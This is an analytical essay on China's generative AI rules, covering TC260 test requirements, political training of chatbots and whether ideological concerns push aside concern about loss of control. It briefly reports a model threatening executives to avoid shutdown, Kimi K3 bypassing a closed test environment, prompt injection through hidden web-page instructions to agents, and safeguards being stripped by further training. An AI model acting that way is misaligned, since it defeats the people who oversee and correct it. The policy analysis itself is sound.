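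A company may still upload one version of a model and file another. For the newsletter ChinaTalk, Yu compared downloadable Chinese models with the versions offered to the Chinese public in early 2024, around the time TC260 published its first document. When she asked Baichuan's model in Chinese about the rule of law, the downloadable version answered that political interference could affect the legal system. The version on the company's website described China as a socialist country ruled by law, with independent courts. Alibaba's official version also defended the Party's position, but in garbled English that referred to "the rule of Frosty". Yu asked only a few questions and the models often changed their answers, so her comparison shows that versions could differ but not how often they did.

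### The sample questions

Neither version of the requirements contains sample questions, but Colville and colleagues discuss some from a set called the Generative AI Service Security Benchmark. They say TC260 "appears" to have written the set as an example for companies, and they expect companies to use their own tests too.

The set treats a wide range of subjects as dangerous. A question about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan comes under separatism, and one about whether foreign media report inaccurately on China comes under harming the image of the state. The only question about biological weapons asks how to use online platforms to accuse a country of developing them without specific evidence. It tests whether a model will help spread a rumour, not whether it would help someone make a weapon. The questions on physical and mental health likewise mainly concern health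 disinformation, and none checks for information that could help someone commit suicide.

Some of the questions look careless. One about making art on the edge of morality is filed under terrorism and extremism, and another about artists who challenge social norms is filed under ethnic hatred. Colville and colleagues conclude that the test treats artwork as a possible form of terrorism. It seems at least as likely that somebody produced the questions in bulk, perhaps with a language model, and sorted them badly. This objection doesn't affect the finding about biological weapons, because that finding concerns the whole set. But if TC260 didn't write the questions, they are poor evidence of what the committee worries about.

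### A warning that disappeared

In Chapter 4 of its 2024 document, TC260 raises concerns familiar to safety researchers elsewhere. It tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people will use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

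Companies don't have to test for the dangers in this warning, though. They assess themselves on chapters 5 to 8, so they don't have to report on chapter 4, and the list of 31 risks doesn't mention deception, self-replication or weapons. A company could count instructions for making a nerve agent as illegal content or as a danger to other people's health, but the document doesn't require it to write any questions on the subject.

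The 2025 standard leaves out the warning and does not mention models that deceive people or copy themselves. It does add other technical checks, such as regular searches for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

The drafters removed political clauses as well as the warning about long-term risks. One had told providers to guide models towards "positive" content, and another had banned training on information that Chinese rules require companies to block. The drafters also dropped a requirement to build only on foundation models that had completed filing, and an assessment of the supply of chips. They cut the whole of chapter 4, which set out general principles, so the warning may have gone because of a change of format. TC260 may also have preferred to deal with loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document that describes the risk in detail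 but doesn't bind companies. The deletion is weak evidence of what the committee fears, but the standard that companies now work from no longer mentions long-term risks.

### Supplying approved text

The security requirements make companies exclude some text from their training data, but neither version requires them to train on official material. Companies must use several sources for each language and combine any foreign text "reasonably" with domestic text, but TC260 sets no ratio.

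Other state bodies produce the approved text, and they started long before Zhao asked for "mainstream corpora" in November 2025. In 2023 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, announced a project to create a "mainstream values corpus" (主流价值语料库), according to the China Media Project. The newspaper has since made several collections of training text. Zhang Yongdong, the chief scientist at one of its laboratories, compared training a model to raising a child, whose character depends on how and where it grows up.

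A subsidiary of the newspaper said such text was needed because only 1.3% of roughly five billion pieces of available training data were in Chinese. Yang Xiaotong gives the same percentage for the Chinese share of text on the internet. Available training data and internet text are different totals, so someone has probably repeated the number without checking what it measured.

The effect of the official collections is hard to judge because the China Media Project gives neither their size nor the names of companies that use them. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that a few thousand articles can be enough to have an effect. But they also found official news throughout ordinary Chinese web text, so a company may get part of the effect without using an official collection.

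The CAC's research institute developed a language model based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and other approved material about cyberspace, which the regulator's magazine announced in May 2024. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, describes a model that could answer questions, write reports and translate between Chinese and English. The institute kept the model closed and was still testing it internally.

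The Financial Times called the model "Chat Xi PT", but Xi's writings are far too short to train a model to write fluent Chinese, let alone English. The Decoder mentions a curated "knowledge base", which could mean that the institute took an ordinary model and gave it approved documents to consult. If so, most of the model's language ability still came from less carefully chosen text. A closed model for writing reports about cyberspace policy is also easier to control than a chatbot that millions of people can ask about anything.

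### What a bad sentence can cost

iFlytek's case shows why companies might do more than the written rules require. The company, which has close links to the state, released version 3.0 of its Spark chatbot in late 2023 and boasted that it had surpassed ChatGPT. Then an article that insulted Mao Zedong spread across the Chinese internet. The China Media Project reports that Spark had generated it, and that people accused the chatbot of "disparaging the great man". The company's shares fell, wiping out $1.6 billion in market value.

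The legal penalties are small by comparison. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, puts the maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law at 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. The fall in iFlytek's market value was roughly a thousand times larger, though the company didn't pay that money out and share prices can recover. Even so, an executive who remembers the episode will worry much more about one viral screenshot than about whether the model scored 91% or 94%.

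This pressure may explain why chatbots are often more cautious than the requirements specify. When the China Media Project later tested Spark, the chatbot described Zhong Nanshan, a doctor the government celebrates for his work during the SARS epidemic. But it replied that it had no information about Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the official cover-up of the same epidemic. A candid answer about Jiang could start another scandal for iFlytek, whereas a useless one would do the company little harm.

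Companies also work hard to avoid such answers. Yu describes two layers of control: training that aligns the model with approved values and a filter that reacts to sensitive words. She also notes that a team of twenty people at DeepSeek wrote safety tests and varied the questions so that users could not easily trick the model.

### The rules in late 2026

Filing has become routine. Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. By October 31, 2026, the CAC had accepted 1,245 filings, and local offices had registered 955 applications that run on filed models. Foreign companies also file. A headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple has completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

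Registrations are growing much faster than filings. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 filings and 598 registrations at the end of June. In the next four months, filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%. This suits the regulator, because an app that runs on a filed model starts with that model's political training. But a fault in one popular model could also appear in hundreds of apps.

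Rules for humanlike chatbots that took effect in July 2026 deal with problems the 2023 Measures barely touched. Mills reports that providers must tell users they are talking to an AI and must not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. These rules partly address the dependence that Jiang and Zheng described among students who confide in chatbots. The CAC has begun to list humanlike services separately in its filing notices, and the latest batch includes one.

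Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and the labels must stay on a file when someone downloads it. In April 2026 the CAC had local authorities sanction several popular apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking this rule. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and to new rules for particular sectors.

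Of these measures, labels come closest to addressing Chen Yixin's complaint that hostile forces use AI to mass-produce political rumours. They should help when an ordinary user in China passes on a fake made with a Chinese app. A foreign intelligence agency will not label its fakes, so the rules depend on Chinese platforms, which must check uploads and add warnings to anything that looks AI-generated.

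## Does the ideological view of AI risk push aside concern about loss of control?

China requires companies to test a chatbot's politics before launch, but its current standard doesn't mention models that deceive people or copy themselves. Fear for the Party's ideology may have crowded out fear of losing control of AI. The two fears could also be related in other ways, and each possibility would produce different evidence.

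If displacement is right, political content takes attention, tests and staff away from work on loss of control, so work on severe risks should shrink or stall wherever political demands grow. If coexistence is right, both worries should appear and grow, with different authors and agencies behind them. Absorption would be harder to spot, because officials could use the same broad words, such as *anquan* and "controllable", for both worries. Keeping AI under control could then come to mean keeping it under the Party's control, and a model that recited the approved line would count as safe.

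Chinese officials write about both risks, which is evidence that the two concerns coexist. Only the political risk has enforceable tests, as we would expect if concern about ideology were pushing aside concern about loss of control. But economic competition and a belief that loss of control is a distant problem probably explain this difference better than ideology does.

### What officials name and what they require

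The fullest official treatment of loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered a third version in September 2026.

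In May 2026 the CAC also issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23*, an earlier issue of the newsletter, finds that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

Beside the articles and rules on ideology, these texts compare as follows.

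| Text and where it appeared | Threat to ideology | Loss of control | Binding duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao Weidong, Study Times, 2025 | Yes, as a threat to culture and values | Not in the translated passages | None |
| Li Shenglong, Red Flag Manuscripts, 2025 | No | One clause | None |
| Chen Yixin, the CAC's magazine, 2026 | Yes | Not among his six risks | None |
| Xi Jinping, speech in Shanghai, 2026 | Only as a threat to cultures in general | Yes | None |
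| Interim Measures, CAC and six other bodies, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, on content |
| TC260 technical document, 2024 | Yes | In a general warning | In practice, on content only |
| National standard GB/T 45654, 2025 | Yes | No | In practice, on content only |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260, 2024 and 2025 | As "challenges to existing social order" | Yes, in detail | None |
| Agent guidelines, CAC and others, 2026 | Not in Reuters' account | Yes | General instructions, with no test in Reuters' account |
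| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | No | No | None for developers |

The last column shows that officials have attached tests to political content but none to loss of control. The closest they come is an instruction in the agent guidelines for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A company could claim to have done that without passing any particular test.

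The middle columns are a small and uneven sample, and a few more speeches could change the balance. They do show that officials have not stopped mentioning loss of control entirely. Both concerns also appear outside official documents. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) includes among its sceptics Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, who warns of "existential risks" and cites a model that threatened company executives to avoid a shutdown. It also quotes the Ministry of State Security's warning that poisoned training data could mislead public opinion. These are very different concerns, and neither seems to have displaced the other.

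The timing also makes it less likely that ideological concerns pushed aside concern about loss of control. Regulators imposed political duties on online feeds before ChatGPT existed, when there was no official programme on loss of control to push aside. And if TC260 had dropped its warning about long-term risks for the sake of ideology, it would presumably have kept the clause on "positive" content, which it cut at the same time.

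In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Remler (2026) argues for a strong version of the view that ideological concerns absorb safety concerns. He writes that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and calls it an instrument of political control. Part of his evidence is that the 2025 Framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. The Framework does group this political danger with technical ones. But it also describes an AI system that copies itself and seeks power, which officials who cared only about censorship would have had no reason to include.

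Remler himself stresses that the Party tolerates no independent centres of power, which points to a different conclusion. An AI system that gathered resources and ignored instructions would be such a centre, so the Party has its own reason to fear losing control of AI.

Absorbing concern about loss of control into the ideological view of AI risk is a bigger problem when officials choose remedies. If they judge control by a model's answers about Taiwan, they may come to trust a system whose behaviour nobody has tested. Xi has said that AI must "always remain under human control", but that doesn't prevent this mistake, because it doesn't specify which humans or how anyone would check.

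### Who is responsible for which risk?

The CAC has the most power over models. It runs the filing system, guided the Framework and issued the agent guidelines, so one regulator handles both risks instead of a separate agency handling each. The CAC is therefore where ideological concerns are most likely to push aside concern about loss of control, since the same officials could have to choose between checking a model's politics and checking its abilities.

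The propaganda system sets the line that models must follow, and the People's Daily supplies approved training text, but propaganda departments have no formal step in the filing process. The Ministry of State Security focuses on foreign enemies. In the article listing his six risks, Chen Yixin also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. That risk is severe, but it comes from an enemy who controls the model well enough to attack with it.

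*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, when the CAC was marginal. The CAC then took over. After ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence and was listed directly after the CAC among the signatories of the Interim Measures. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models.

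Several of these bodies responded to OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent, when it became hugely popular in China in early 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* (Concordia AI, 2026) recounts the official response. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged insecure versions. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make an agent leak data, and that agents might misread what users wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

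This is the clearest example of coexistence, because the ministry's concern about misinformation didn't stop anyone else from working on technical faults. But in Concordia AI's account, none of the three bodies warned about an agent that resists its user.

China also has many agencies with an interest in frontier AI but no evaluator with clear authority over it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know how to test advanced models can't stop a launch, and the officials with that power don't know how to test for the most serious dangers. It finds a similar gap in the United States.

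The China AI Safety and Development Association is on the expert side of that gap. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it grew out of an internationally connected group that wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks with foreigners and still fit into Chinese politics. The association gives concern about loss of control an institutional base, but it lacks a regulator's powers.

A working group that TC260 set up in March 2026 might narrow the gap. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, leads it, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating IT security. At its first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. The group gives people who understand severe risks a formal role in the committee that writes China's AI tests. But the six priorities that TC260 published in April include agent safety, guardrails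 and humanlike chatbots, and don't name loss of control or ideology.

### Can a system for checking answers find dangerous abilities?

Political regulation might help with severe risks by giving regulators tools and experience they can reuse. Singer and Sheehan describe a precedent in the rules on recommendation feeds, which created a compulsory register of algorithms that officials later adapted for generative AI. The CAC's staff also gained practical experience with companies and their products, and learned what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

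The same thing could happen again. The CAC can already delay a launch until a model passes review, whereas American officials have much less authority. According to the Asia Society briefing, a June 2026 executive order lets agencies examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees.

China's political tests measure a model's answers, which don't show everything it can do. If the CAC added 500 questions about nerve agents and self-copying to the set that a model should refuse, a model could pass by refusing them all, but that would show only that it refuses direct requests. To find out whether it can help, evaluators have to get around the refusals, give the model tools and several attempts, and see how far it gets with a realistic task. Such testing matters especially for China because so many Chinese models are free to download. Remler points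 out that users can strip out even strong safeguards at little cost by training a model further.

To test for loss of control, evaluators have to watch what a model does, for example by giving an agent a goal, access to a computer and an opportunity to break the rules. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a closed environment in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. A model could meet the standard for all 31 risks that TC260 lists and still be able to bypass such an environment.

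Filing also covers only public services, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. A check before public launch may come too late to stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

The CAC could therefore extend its legal authority to severe risks quite easily, but its question banks and keyword lists would mostly not be suited to them. Other Chinese institutions have begun to develop the missing expertise. Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks and published its own test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An undated Concordia AI slide deck finds that Chinese evaluation research used to concentrate on toxicity, bias and content security, but now focuses more on power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse.

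CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But companies choose whether to take part, since CAICT invites them to register, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. Its published results are anonymous, and in 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark. Chinese authorities started work on another benchmark in July 2026, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what it addresses. These are useful to measure, but they are very different risks from a model escaping its testers' control.

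### How Chinese developers test for severe risks

There is little public evidence that Chinese companies test for severe risks. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

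These figures count only published tests, and companies may have tested more models in private. Many certainly did so for political content, since filing requires it. Unpublished tests for severe risks are less likely, because filing doesn't require them.

That makes silence about severe risks a little more telling than silence about politics.

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all failed on existential safety and on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. The Index describes complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards existential risk. This criticism fits the view that ideological concerns push aside concern about loss of control, since a company that does only what the regulator checks will mostly test for political problems.

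The grades of Western companies make this explanation less convincing. Mistral, a French company, also failed both categories and finished below all three Chinese companies overall. Meta and xAI also failed on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. Being free of political tests evidently isn't enough to make a company test for catastrophic risks. The three leaders on risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also make some of the most capable models, so how advanced a company's models are may matter more than censorship. The Institute relies mainly on public information, which lowers the grades of companies that disclose little, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer its survey.

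At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI also agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, with thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. None of them had done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five of the other 17 signatories had also failed to publish one. The Chinese record is worse, but it is hard to infer much about why from three companies.

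Remler has more direct evidence about companies' priorities. He reports that no Chinese developer's technical paper mentions testing for biological risks. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% in later releases, and that of ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. But DeepSeek's political training seems to have become more thorough. In Chinese-language tests by the US government, the share of Party talking points in its answers rose from 9.3% to 25.7% between two versions released four months apart.

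Companies seem to attend to the behaviour that outsiders check. The CAC checks politics before a public launch, and for a while nobody put much pressure on companies over biology. This is a weaker effect than political controls pushing biology safeguards aside, because Tencent and ByteDance apparently fixed the biology refusals without having to relax their political controls. The comparison also mixes different companies, so it can't show that any one of them traded biology safeguards for political controls.

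More recent news is mixed. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By October it had also covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

### Competition, confidence or a distant danger

Competition with the United States is an obvious reason for the missing duties, since a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to require tests that could delay its best models. The Carnegie Endowment describes AI safety as a potential priority for Chinese policy, though secondary to economic growth. Washington faces the same pressure, and the June order is voluntary partly because many policymakers think regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage.

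But political tests also take companies time and money, and China kept them. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leadership uses technology for growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. The CAC wrote its rules on feeds and deepfakes between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy rebounded, growing by 8.4% in 2021.

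Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as economic growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022. The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After academics objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, the CAC softened the final version. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence, and new controls followed, including the labelling rules and reported travel restrictions on some DeepSeek staff. But the economy remained weak, so Singer and Sheehan don't predict how far the tightening will go.

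The theory fits the changes in strictness fairly well, but four periods are not many to test it on. It also leaves out the minimum of political control that the Party seems to keep whether it feels weak or confident. The cycle affects how much the Party adds to that minimum. The Interim Measures and TC260's first requirements both date from the years when China felt weak, and both kept the core political prohibitions. TC260 then dropped some political clauses in 2025, after confidence had returned.

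Singer and Sheehan's history is also evidence that the ideological view doesn't push aside concern about loss of control, although they don't present it that way. Senior academics close to the government began to raise loss of control while political rules were loosening, but interest kept rising after DeepSeek, when the rules were tightening again. Xi warned of unprecedented risks, sixteen companies announced safety commitments, and the China AI Safety and Development Association began work. If ideological control pushed out concern about severe risks, that concern should have faded in 2025.

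Competition and ideology are hard to separate. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, writes that ChatGPT made China anxious both about losing the technological race and about the security of its ideology and regime. China responded by regulating generative AI and building up its own, and DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States. Zeng analyses this as part of a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Ideology could harm safety indirectly through this cycle, because distrust of American models' politics is another reason to build Chinese ones quickly, which leaves companies less time to test them.

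Another, simpler explanation is that officials see loss of control as a distant risk. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that highly capable AI could escape control but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. An official who shares that view would describe the danger in a framework and leave compulsory tests for later, which is roughly what China has done. If this explanation is right, China should impose duties as the danger starts to look closer. The timing of the agent guidelines, which came out about two months after the OpenClaw craze, slightly supports it.

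### The opposite complaint

Some critics of the Party have the opposite worry, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the political control governments already exercise through AI. Remler accuses the Western AI community of fixating on American frontier systems, and says safety researchers treat misuse and loss of control as technical problems while ignoring geopolitics. One of his examples is a leaked dataset, analysed by the China Media Project, from a server linked to Baidu. It contained instructions for models to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring", with political, social and military material as the highest priority.

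A model that does this job is under control, so even a perfect test for loss of control wouldn't flag it. The complaint fairly describes what safety researchers measure. For instance, none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is devoted to censorship, although three of the nine companies it grades are Chinese.

Chinese readers get a similarly partial picture. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese online media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. The summaries were urgent and credible but often avoided sensitive subjects such as the Party's control, so a reader could learn a lot about AI escaping everyone's control but very little about AI serving the state too well. Censorship explains this gap better than distraction by superintelligence does, because Chinese editors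 would have to be careful about the Party's use of AI even if nobody wrote about superintelligence.
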